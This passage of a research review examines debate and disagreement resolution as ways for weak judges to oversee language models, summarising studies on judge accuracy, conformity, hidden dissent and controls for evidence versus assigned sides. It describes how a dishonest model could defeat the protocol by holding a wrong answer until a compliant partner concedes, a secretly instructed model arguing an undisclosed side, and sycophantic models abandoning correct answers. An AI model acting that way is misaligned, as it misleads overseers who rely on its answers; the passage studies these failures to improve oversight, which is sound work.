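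The advantage also depended on the judge. For GPT-4o and Claude, the researchers added GPT-4 as a third judge and ranked the judges on each set of questions by how well they did alone. Resolution beat debate by 6.3 points with the weakest judges, but trailed it by 3.7 and 2.8 points with the two stronger groups.

### Three ways a discussion can end

The models can agree on the truth, agree on an error, or still disagree when their turns run out. The judge's accuracy is then approximately

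(1 − ε) × P(agree on the truth) + P(still disagree) × q,

where ε is the chance that the judge overrules an agreed answer and q is the chance that it picks the right side of a remaining disagreement. Agreement on an error adds almost nothing, because the judge would have to reject the agreed answer and then find the right one.

The prompt allowed the judge, GPT-4o-mini, to overrule the models, but the judge accepted 605 of the 607 answers they agreed on. Only 12 discussions ended in disagreement, so the judge had to choose between two sides on about 2% of the questions. The 62.1% score is essentially how often the two models ended up agreeing on the correct answer. A rule that accepted every agreed answer would have scored about the same without a judge.

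Whether the models reached the truth depended on which one conceded. The counts Jiang and colleagues report for each kind of move imply the following rates per turn.

| Model | Gave up a right answer | Gave up a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 49% |
| GLM-4.6 | 59% | 69% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 27% | 48% |

GPT-4o nearly always gave up its answer, much like the models in other studies that yielded to their peers. It did so equally often whether it was right or wrong, so its change of mind was no evidence of which answer was correct. Kimi was almost twice as likely to give up a wrong answer as a right one, which helps explain why its discussions with GLM went better.

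If the two models choose independently in each turn, these rates imply that GPT-4o and Claude would end up agreeing on the truth 68% of the time when Claude started out right, but only 38% of the time when GPT-4o did. For GLM and Kimi, the figures are 78% when Kimi started out right and 53% when GLM did. This rough calculation comes within two percentage points of the judges' average accuracy for each pair. When the more compliant model is right, it often abandons its answer before the judge sees anyone defend it.

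Jiang and colleagues instead emphasise calibration, or how well the models' stated confidence matched their accuracy. They converted low, medium and high confidence to 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 and calculated Brier scores, on which lower is better. Scores were 0.07 to 0.14 when a model ended a turn with the right answer and 0.41 to 0.55 when it ended with a wrong one. But a model that always reported high confidence would score 0.06 when right and 0.56 when wrong, so the gap mostly shows that the models were confident whether they were right or wrong.

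This also weakens the paper's theorem that resolution beats debate when the judge is weak enough and both models are well calibrated. The proof guarantees that the models agree on the truth with probability at least 1 − 8β, where β is the less calibrated model's average score. On the scale used in the experiment, β can't go below 0.0625, so the guaranteed probability can't exceed 50%.

### Pushing the models towards agreement

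In a further test on the 126 GPQA questions, the researchers told either GPT-4o or Claude to be sycophantic. Without that instruction, 85 final answers were correct, compared with 86 when GPT-4o received it and 85 when Claude did. Telling the models to resist agreement instead gave 84 and 86 correct answers, respectively.

This doesn't show that the procedure is safe from models that concede too easily. The sycophancy prompt told a model to flatter the other model and avoid contradicting it, but the stated goal was to get the other model to adopt the flatterer's position. The prompt therefore tested flattery as a means of persuasion more than willingness to concede. GPT-4o was also already giving up most of its answers, so it had little room to become more compliant.

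### What the comparison leaves out

The researchers kept only questions on which one model was right and the other wrong. That makes the results easy to score, but an overseer without an answer key can't apply the same filter. In practice, models sometimes disagree when both are wrong, and if they give the same wrong answer, this procedure never starts a discussion.

An overseer who knew from past results which model in each pair was better, Claude or Kimi, could have got slightly more correct answers by skipping the discussion. Always taking that model's first answer would have been right 64.6% of the time, compared with 62.1% after discussion.

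A second analysis partly answers this objection. The researchers dropped questions until each model in a pair was right about half the time, so neither was more reliable. Judges then averaged about 59% accuracy after resolution and 42% after debate. The resolution discussions therefore helped judges beyond letting them defer to the stronger model, although accuracy on HLE was below 50%. In debates, these weak judges seem to have found the false cases more persuasive, since 42% implies a truth advantage d of about −0.3 in the toy model, assuming the judge always picked one of the two answers.

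Jiang and colleagues assume that the models follow instructions and reason reliably. They acknowledge that a dishonest model would defeat their procedure, but say that debate is "similarly vulnerable". This comparison seems too generous to disagreement resolution. Debate is designed for cases where one side argues for a falsehood, and its rules require the other side to keep opposing it. In disagreement resolution, a dishonest model only has to hold its position until its partner concedes. If GPT-4o abandoned correct answers at a rate of 86% per turn, a partner that never conceded would almost always persuade it within five turns. A judge that accepts nearly every agreement would then confirm the error.

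### When a group hides its dissent

In larger groups, an agreed answer can conceal members who privately disagree. Mansuri, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld*, use a simple model to work out when a discussion can correct a wrong majority. It depends on three rates:

- c is how often an agent that privately disagrees with the visible majority states the majority's answer anyway.
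- a is how often an agent that does this also comes to hold that answer.
- γ is the net rate at which visible dissent moves agents from wrong answers to right ones.

In each round, a small minority with the right answer is multiplied by about 1 + (1 − c)γ − ca. It grows only if c is below a critical value

c* = γ/(γ + a).

For example, if γ is 0.6 and a is 0.5, the group can recover only if agents hide their dissent less than about 55% of the time.

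The researchers estimated these rates for nine language models by asking each agent for a private answer alongside its public one. Discussion improved accuracy more when agents were told to answer honestly, and less when they were told to value cohesion. Forcing every agent to repeat the majority's answer nearly eliminated the benefit of discussion. Forcing agents to state their own answers helped only GPT-4o-mini out of four models tested, because the other three already gave their private answers in public.

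Models that reasoned before answering stayed above the critical value whatever instructions they were given. They hid their disagreement less often, but were more likely to change both their private and public answers to match the majority. Turning reasoning off made discussion more useful. There is no critical value when each agent sees only one other agent, so the result applies to larger groups but not to Jiang and colleagues' pairs.

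### Debaters who pick their own positions

Letting models choose their positions can also fail when the judge sees every argument. In February 2026, Elasky and Nakasako reported on debates of this kind. Either two models each proposed a solution, or one proposed a solution and the other criticised it. The judge could accept both sides or neither. GPT-5-nano judged debates by GPT-5-mini, and Qwen3-4B judged debates by Qwen3-8B, on programming problems and ARC-AGI visual puzzles.

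Judges were less accurate after debate than after consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions. Four conditions were tied, and in one, judges were more accurate after debate, by 5.1 points. In nearly every condition, judges did at least as well when they saw only the proposed solutions and no speeches. Debates between two proposers changed 21% of verdicts from that baseline, and about three-quarters of those changes were for the worse. Separate speeches from two consultants changed under 5%.

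The gap was largest on programming problems where both of GPT-5-mini's solutions had failed. The judge gave the right verdict 11% of the time after debate and 62% after consultancy. Elasky and Nakasako suggest that a judge who watches two confident debaters answer each other's objections concludes that one of them must be right.

That explanation is plausible, but faults in the problems also affect judges' scores. The problems came from BigCodeBench, and judges' accuracy rose by 20 to 25 points when the researchers repaired its broken tests and ambiguous instructions.

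Debate's only win was on ARC-AGI, the harder of the two sets of tasks, after the researchers generated four versions of each speech and kept the highest-scoring one. With this selection, the judge's accuracy rose from 72.6% to 80.1% in debate and fell from 78.0% to 75.0% in consultancy. Better arguments may therefore help debate more than consultancy on hard problems, though the same selection slightly favored consultancy on the programming tasks.

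### A guaranteed challenge or a meaningful agreement

When models choose their own positions, both their agreement and their disagreement are evidence, as with the critic that was free to endorse a solution. If two assessors are again each right 80% of the time, with an error correlation of 0.36, then out of 1,000 questions they would agree on the right answer to about 698 and on the same wrong answer to about 98, which neither would argue against.

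When the models are assigned opposing sides, the judge sees an objection to each of those agreed answers, but would see one whether the answer was right or wrong.

If the truth advantage d is 1, a judge who ignored the earlier agreement and picked the stronger case would be right 76% of the time. This judge would catch about 74 of the 98 shared errors but overturn about 167 right answers. A judge who treated the agreement as evidence, and rejected an agreed answer only when the case against it outweighed that evidence, would catch about 24 shared errors and overturn about 13 right answers.

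An overseer could therefore combine the two methods by asking the models separately and then assigning one of them to attack any answer they share. In this example, the net gain is only about 11 answers in 1,000. Even that gain depends on the truth being as persuasive when the models share an error as it is elsewhere, which may be optimistic, because an answer that misled both models could easily mislead the judge too.

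## Experiments that separate evidence from instructions as the cause of disagreement

When an overseer assigns a model to attack an answer, the judge can't tell from the transcript whether the model would have objected anyway. An experimenter can find out by running the debate many times, changing only the instructions or only the evidence between runs.

The Teena debate would suit such an experiment. The original story contradicts the claim that Eddie teaches Teena about isotopes on the hike, because that conversation takes place at dinner. An experimenter could move the conversation to the hike, so that the story supports the claim, or delete it, so that the story contains no evidence either way. A model would read one of these three versions and get one of three instructions: argue for the claim, argue against it, or simply answer the question.

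In each of the nine combinations, the experimenter records the model's expressed stance and its held answer. To get the held answer, they ask for the model's own view in a copy of the conversation without the instruction to argue.

### A worked example

This table uses invented figures. Each one is the percentage of runs in which the model's text, or its held answer, supports the claim.

| Instruction | Text, story supports | Text, no evidence | Text, story contradicts | Held answer, story supports | Held answer, no evidence | Held answer, story contradicts |
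|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argue for | 100 | 98 | 87 | 90 | 56 | 16 |
| None | 88 | 50 | 12 | 88 | 50 | 12 |
| Argue against | 13 | 2 | 0 | 86 | 44 | 8 |

The *instruction effect* is the average of the "argue for" row minus the average of the "argue against" row. For the texts it is

(100 + 98 + 87)/3 − (13 + 2 + 0)/3 = 95 − 5 = 90 points.

The *evidence effect* is the average of the column where the story supports the claim minus the average of the column where it contradicts the claim:

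(100 + 88 + 13)/3 − (87 + 12 + 0)/3 = 67 − 33 = 34 points.

The *interaction* is how much the evidence effect depends on the instruction. Without an assigned side, the evidence moves the texts by 88 − 12 = 76 points. With an assigned side, it moves them by only 13 points, whichever side the model has. The interaction is 76 − 13 = 63 points, and the average evidence effect of 34 matches neither case. Dietrich's finding that models keep a role less often when the facts oppose it would appear here as the 87 and the 13.

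The held answers show the opposite pattern, with an instruction effect of 54 − 46 = 8 points, an evidence effect of 88 − 12 = 76 points, and an interaction of zero. These models argue whatever they are told to argue, but their held answers still mostly follow the story.

If two of these models debate on opposite sides and their lapses are independent, their texts contradict each other in 87% of debates when the story settles the question and in 96% when it doesn't. Their held answers differ in 21% of debates when the story settles the question and in 51% when it doesn't. So the instructions cause almost all of the disagreement that the judge sees, while the hidden disagreement between held answers depends on the evidence, since it falls by more than half when the story contains the relevant passage.

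### The closest published designs

*BeliefScope* (Guo and Cui, 2026) varies evidence and pressure independently, rather than evidence and assigned sides. A model judges a fixed claim, such as that a patient should receive antibiotics, after reading either a relevant new fact or an uninformative cue that favors the same conclusion. It also reads a message from someone with a stake in the decision, who either pushes for a conclusion or expresses no preference. The effect of evidence is the difference in the model's judgment between the fact and the cue, averaged over the cases with and without pressure.

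In half of the 36 scenarios, the evidence and pressure favor the claim, and in the other half they oppose it. This way, a model that tends to say yes doesn't look as though it responded to the evidence or the pressure.

Guo and Cui also measure how far pressure moves answers, regardless of direction. If pressure moves half the answers 20 points towards the favored conclusion and the other half 20 points away, the average effect is 0 but the average movement is 20 points. They needed this measure because some instructions made models follow pressure less by moving their answers the opposite way. The study used small models, mainly Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B. Broad differences between the models could change with the control, sampling settings or response format, so an effect measured in one setup may not hold in another.

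The models in that study always gave their own judgment instead of arguing an assigned side. Siahkamari, Nguyen and MacNeil (2026) assigned sides in *To Manipulate or Not* but didn't vary the evidence. They ran 480 20-round conversations about climate change, using GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite in every pairing. In each conversation, one model had to argue that humans are the main cause, argue that natural processes are, or stay neutral. Its partner had no assigned position. Both models also rated the claim outside the conversation, on a scale from 0 (strongest support for natural causes) to 6 (strongest support for human causation).

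Before the conversation began, models assigned to the human-cause side gave an average rating of 5.94, and those assigned to the natural-cause side gave 2.59. The rating was meant to be the model's own, but the instructions made a difference of 3.35 points. After 20 rounds, the difference was 1.27 points (5.16 against 3.89).

These ratings are hard to interpret. Only the assigned positions could have produced the initial gap, so the models must have had their assignments in context when they rated the claim, and they may just have stayed in role. The later narrowing is also ambiguous. When Luna had an assigned position, its rating moved about 1.2 points towards human causation on average. Luna may have been responding to its partner's arguments or returning to its usual rating, which averaged 5.91 without an assigned position. Varying the evidence would have helped distinguish these explanations.

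Siahkamari and colleagues also tracked each model's stance during the conversation. They moved a model's score one point towards its partner each time it accepted the partner's argument, and one point away each time it rejected one. These scores matched the separate ratings only about a third of the time. Part of the mismatch probably comes from the scoring rule, because rejecting three weak arguments moves a model's score three points away from its partner even if its stance hasn't changed.

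### What each control rules out

Suppose debater B defends the isotope lesson, reads A's reply about the dinner scene, and then gives the uranium hunt as its own answer. A's evidence may have caused the change, but other causes are possible.

Models sometimes change an answer just because someone asks again. The experimenter can measure how often this happens by asking B to answer again without showing it A's reply. Models also conform to each other's answers, so the experimenter can show B only A's answer, without the quotation from the story. If B switches as often as it does when it sees the quotation, the quotation made no difference.

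To check that B isn't just reacting to extra text, the experimenter can replace A's reply with neutral filler of equal length.

Carro and colleagues (2025) swapped the debaters' sides, which shows whether a debater won because it is better at debating. Swapping sides can't show whether an answer wins because it is true or because it sounds more likely, so to test that, the experimenter has to change which answer is true.

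Finally, an experimenter could give the debaters different information by letting A read only about the hike and B only about the dinner. They would then have a good reason to disagree until they exchanged what they knew. If the answers they held still differed after that, the cause would more likely be stubbornness, the assignment or poor reasoning than missing information.

### Hostile words, stable answers

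Qian varied the instructions but not the evidence. Groups of two or three models discussed 50 survey questions, such as whether a university education is more important for a boy than for a girl. Each model first answered separately and then replied to another model's arguments.

For each reply, the model received an instruction to seek common ground, an instruction to attack every position and agree only if convinced, or no instruction about tone. Along with the reply, it rated how much it agreed with the message it was answering and gave its current answer to the survey question. The other models received only the reply.

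Some groups consisted of three copies of GPT-5.6 Terra, some of three different GPT-5.6 models, and some of Terra, Qwen3.8-27B and Thinking Machines' Inkling. Depending on the group, models strongly agreed with 70.7–96.3% of messages under friendly instructions and 9.5–19.3% under hostile ones. With no instruction about tone, they strongly agreed with 64.7–92.4%, so these models agree with each other by default.

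Hostility had a milder effect when a model was paired with a copy of itself. These pairs usually moved from strong agreement to agreement with reservations. They disagreed in 12.0% of hostile replies, compared with 43.7% for pairs of models from different companies. Outright rejection occurred in only 9 of 7,797 replies.

The models' ratings usually matched what they wrote. Gemini 3.8 Flash sorted a sample of the replies into four categories without seeing the ratings or the instructions, and it chose the same category as the model that wrote the reply 82–92% of the time.

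Yet the models hardly ever changed their answers to the survey questions. In two-model debates, they did so in 4–5% of turns and ended with their original answer in 92–97% of cases. Qian doesn't break these changes down by tone, but the effect of tone can't have been large. With the three tones used about equally often, even if every change had happened under one tone, models would have changed their answers in only about 16% of the turns with that tone.

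Some of this stability may come from having stated an answer. Qwen gave the option it went on to choose a probability of 45.9% before its first answer, and 93.0% once that answer was part of the conversation. For Inkling, the probability rose from 77.7% to 98.7%. Asking debaters for their own answers at the start, and leaving those answers in the conversation, may therefore make the answers harder to change.

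Qian used filler to test whether arguments had any subtler effect. Qwen and Inkling rated their own earlier statements from 1 to 7 after reading either the other model's argument or a bland sentence about a moderator, repeated to about the same length. When the two models disagreed, Qwen's rating averaged 6.74 after the filler and 5.81 after the argument, while Inkling's barely differed (6.97 and 6.84). So the content of an argument could lower Qwen's rating of its own reasons, even though Qwen almost always kept its conclusion.

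### A secret instruction to disagree

Qian then intervened at 300 points in the recorded debates between models from different companies. At each point, Qian secretly instructed the model whose turn it was to oppose the main conclusion of the message it was answering, and not to mention the assignment. Its partner then replied as usual.

| | Original debate | With the secret instruction |
|---|---|---|
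| Instructed model strongly agreed | 52.3% | 0% |
| Partner strongly agreed | 50.0% | 6.3% |
| Partner disagreed with reservations | 25.7% | 76.0% |
| Partner changed its answer | 6.4% | 7.7% |
| Partner's written conclusion changed | 5.0% | 6.7% |

The partner's disagreement tripled, but we would expect this even if its view hadn't changed. The ratings are about the other model's message, not the survey question. Two models that both reject the claim about boys and university agree with each other. If one starts defending the claim, the other will disagree with that model just by keeping its view.

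The difference in changed answers is about four cases in 300, which could easily be chance. Forced opposition could still have an effect of a few percentage points, but it clearly did not change many answers.

The experiment measured the partner's answer and did not test whether the instructed model's dissent was sincere. Qian's response format couldn't have shown this, because it required each model's stated answer to be consistent with the reasoning in its reply. A model secretly instructed to argue a side would have had to report that side as its own view.

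The survey questions also had no correct answers, so we cannot tell whether a partner that kept its answer was rightly resisting an unfounded objection or wrongly ignoring a sound one.

Qian suggests that the models rarely changed their positions because they all had the same information. In one exception, Terra had said that homosexuality is not a moral issue, but switched to calling it morally acceptable after Inkling pointed out how people ordinarily understand the survey question, which Terra hadn't considered. Qian recommends giving models different information or tools, but leaves a direct test to future work.

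### Changes of mind without a peer

*Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used questions with correct answers and didn't assign sides. Five copies of GPT-4o, which is much older than current models, answered 4,900 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro. The researchers followed up 1,040 questions on which the copies disagreed, which gave them 5,200 answers. From each answer, they ran three separate continuations, in which the model reconsidered alone, saw the other four answers, or saw those answers with the reasoning behind them.

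| What the model saw | Answers that changed | Individual accuracy, disputed questions | Majority-vote accuracy, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | | 36.88% | 76.22% |
| Nothing new | 36.98% | 42.17% | 77.35% |
| The others' answers | 46.85% | 44.48% | 77.18% |
| The others' answers and reasoning | 50.56% | 45.87% | 77.35% |

With no peer present, 37% of the answers changed. Without this control, an experimenter might have concluded that the peers changed about half the answers.

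Of the 3,277 answers that models kept after reconsidering, 960 (29.3%) switched to another model's answer when the models could see their peers' answers without the reasoning. Another 487 switched only when the reasoning was also visible. These 487 changes seem to have depended on the reasoning, and they did not improve accuracy overall: 146 went from wrong to right, 166 from right to wrong, and 175 from one wrong answer to another.

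That comparison makes the reasoning look slightly worse than it is, because a model can copy a right answer only if a peer has one. Among models that were wrong and had kept their answer when alone, 49% had no peer with the right answer. Hao and colleagues therefore looked only at wrong models with at least one correct peer, compared them with models that were right, and adjusted for how many peers supported each model's answer. When models saw only their peers' answers, the wrong models adopted the right answer 33% of the time, and the right models adopted a wrong one 24% of the time. When they also saw the reasoning, these rates were 40% and 32%.

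The models favored the truth by a similar margin in both conditions, 8 or 9 points. Adding the reasoning made them more likely to switch but no better at choosing when to.

The majority vote was no more accurate after full discussion than after each copy reconsidered alone. Compared with reconsidering alone, discussion changed 107 majority answers from wrong to right and 107 from right to wrong, and it used 57% more tokens.

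Even asking a model to answer again can influence its answer. On science questions from GPQA, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when asked to answer again and 16.7% when asked to reconsider. Most debate prompts invite reconsideration, so a control without a peer should use the same wording as the debate.

Models also differ a lot in how often they change their answers. On MMLU-Pro, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 12% of its disputed answers when reconsidering alone, and Qwen3-Plus changed 74%. Qwen3-Plus changed fewer, 48%, when it could see what its peers had said. A baseline measured on one model therefore can't be used for another.

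### Persuasive content that is false

In another experiment, Hao and colleagues varied what a single peer said to defend a wrong answer. They told the model that its own earlier answer was correct, then recorded how often it switched. The 500 cases came from questions on which GPT-4o had seemed easy to mislead, so the rates are higher than they would be in an ordinary discussion.

| What the peer provided | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
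|---|---|---|---|
| The wrong answer alone | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| A statement that it is correct | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
| General remarks that don't solve the problem | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| A plausible but wrong argument about the question | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

Empty remarks raised GPT-4o's rate and lowered DeepSeek's. A specific argument was more effective than empty remarks for all three models. The argument was also about 100 tokens longer, and the experiment had no filler of the same length. But length alone probably doesn't explain DeepSeek's result, because DeepSeek became more resistant when empty remarks made the message longer.

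So models respond to the content of an argument, and here the content was false. Finding that debaters change their answers only when they hear reasons rules out simple conformity, but it doesn't show that they are following evidence. To show that, their answers would have to depend on what is true.

### An objection with the content removed

In *Benchmarks Don't Talk Back*, Abbasloo and Cheng (2026) trained models to decide whether an objection is sound. A model answers a question. In a separate context, the same model has to argue against that answer, even if the answer seems correct. Back in its original role, the model reads the objection, rules on whether the answer proposed in the objection is right, and gives a final answer. Training rewards correct answers and correct rulings.

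The objections result entirely from instructions, so the model is in much the same position as the judge of an assigned-side debate, except that one of the two cases is its own.

The researchers tested the models with 17 challengers, 15 of which were outside models. They separated the questions where only the model was right from those where only the challenger was right.

| | Kept a right answer | Accepted a right challenge |
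|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, before training | 53.3% | 84.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, after training | 88.9% | 53.3% |
| Gemma-2 9B, before training | 25.1% | 93.2% |
| Gemma-2 9B, after training | 89.5% | 55.4% |

Training made both models much more stubborn, but also more discerning as measured by the odds ratio, which separates the two traits. Before training, Qwen's odds of ending on the right answer were 0.533/0.467 = 1.14 when it should have held firm and 0.841/0.159 = 5.29 when it should have given way. The odds ratio is the product of these, 6.0. A model that ignored challenges, or accepted them at a fixed rate regardless of merit, would score 1. Training raised Qwen's ratio to 9.1 and Gemma's from 4.6 to 10.6.

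Both models therefore became better at telling sound challenges from unsound ones, but Qwen improved less than its overall accuracy suggests. Its accuracy after a challenge rose from 63.5% to 75.8%, while the simple average of its two rates rose only from 68.7% to 71.1%. The test contained about three times as many occasions to hold firm as to give way, so holding firm more often would raise overall accuracy even without better judgment. Gemma's average rose much more, from 59.2% to 72.5%.

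To test whether the objections needed any content, Abbasloo and Cheng trained another version of Qwen with the same vague passage every time. The passage contained a complaint about lack of rigour and a hint of a subtle oversight, but no specific error. On nine public benchmarks, training with real objections raised accuracy after a challenge by 5.9 points, and training with the vague passage raised it by 2.7.

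The other 3.2 points reflect the loss of both the content and the training feedback that depends on it, as the researchers acknowledge. The vague passage proposes no answer, so the training software always counted it as wrong, and the model was never rewarded for accepting a challenge or penalised for refusing a sound one. Using objections that name an answer without giving reasons would separate the two losses, because a ruling on such an objection could still be right or wrong.

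### Agents whose response to evidence is known

All these studies try to infer how strongly a model responds to evidence. Yang, Flechtner and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Engine*, instead built agents in which the researcher sets it. A program outside the language model keeps track of the agent's stance. It extracts the arguments from each message, gives each a strength s between 0 and 1, and computes

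L = Σ p ln(1 + sγ),

where p is +1 for an argument in favor of the claim and −1 for one against. For the arguments that the agent starts with, γ is a setting called *prior anchoring*. For arguments it hears later, γ is its *evidence uptake*. The program converts L into a stance of 2/(1 + e^(−L)) − 1, which runs from −1 to 1, and tells the language model to write accordingly.

Suppose an agent starts with one supporting argument of strength 0.8 and an anchoring of 1. L is then ln 1.8, and the stance is 0.29. The agent then receives an equally strong argument against the claim. Its stance falls to 0 with an uptake of 1, falls to about 0.13 with an uptake of 0.5, and stays at 0.29 with an uptake of 0.

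In debates about compulsory voting, agents running on GPT-4o-mini started with a stance of 0.93. After 15 rounds of counterarguments, their stance was 0.81 with an uptake of 0.2 and −0.49 with an uptake of 1. A separate test confirmed that the stance shows in the writing: another model estimated it from only the proposition and the text, and its estimates had a correlation of 0.96 with the setting.

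The same formula reconstructed people's opinions only slightly better than assuming that nobody changes their mind. For 2,495 participants in online discussions, its typical error on the −1 to 1 scale was 0.466, compared with 0.489 for the no-change assumption. The improvement was much larger for people who moved toward the evidence (0.395 against 0.718), but the researchers could identify those people only from their final opinions.

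As Yang and colleagues say, the Belief Engine can't show how a language model updates its own beliefs, because the program imposes the stance. It could still help check the factorial design. An experimenter could run agents with an uptake of 0 and agents with an uptake of 1 through the nine combinations. A sound analysis should find that evidence has almost no effect on the first group and a large effect on the second. Guo and Cui did a similar check with simulated responses whose causes they knew, and found conditions in which their method couldn't reliably separate evidence from pressure.

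### The strongest test these designs allow

For an overseer, the outcome that matters is the judge's verdict. An experimenter could keep both debaters' assignments fixed and edit the hidden story so that a different answer becomes true. The evidence effect on the verdict would be

P(judge picks A, given a story that makes A true) − P(judge picks A, given a story that makes A false).

If the judge picks A in 76% of debates about the version in which A is true and 24% of debates about the version in which A is false, the effect is 52 points and the judge is right 76% of the time, which corresponds to a truth advantage d of 1 in the toy model. If the judge picks A 70% of the time in both versions, the effect is zero. An experimenter who had tested only the version in which A is true would have reported 70% accuracy, even though the judge was only responding to how likely A sounds.

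Debates about a story with the relevant passage removed would directly measure the judge's own preferences. This would address the main problem with the 2025 debates by Carro and colleagues, where those preferences could explain the results.

The full test would also include the other controls:

- The debaters swap sides.
- The experimenter asks for each debater's held answer before and after the debate, in copies of the conversation without the assignment or the debater's own earlier answers.
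- In some runs, filler or a bare answer replaces each rebuttal.
- In others, each debater reads a different half of the story.
- Two models with no assigned sides answer the same questions, to show how much disagreement the evidence produces by itself.

The central part of the experiment doesn't need to be large. Two versions of each of 200 stories, with two assignments of sides, would give 800 debates. The margin of error on the judge's accuracy would be about 3.5 percentage points if the debates were independent, and about 7 if the judge always got all four debates on a story right or all four wrong.

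None of these studies includes that central part. Guo and Cui varied the evidence but assigned no sides. Siahkamari and colleagues did assign sides, but they did not vary the evidence. Hao and colleagues had correct answers and good controls for peer influence, but no advocates and no judge. None of the studies asked an advocate for its own answer outside its role, or gave two debaters different private information and checked whether they still disagreed after sharing it.
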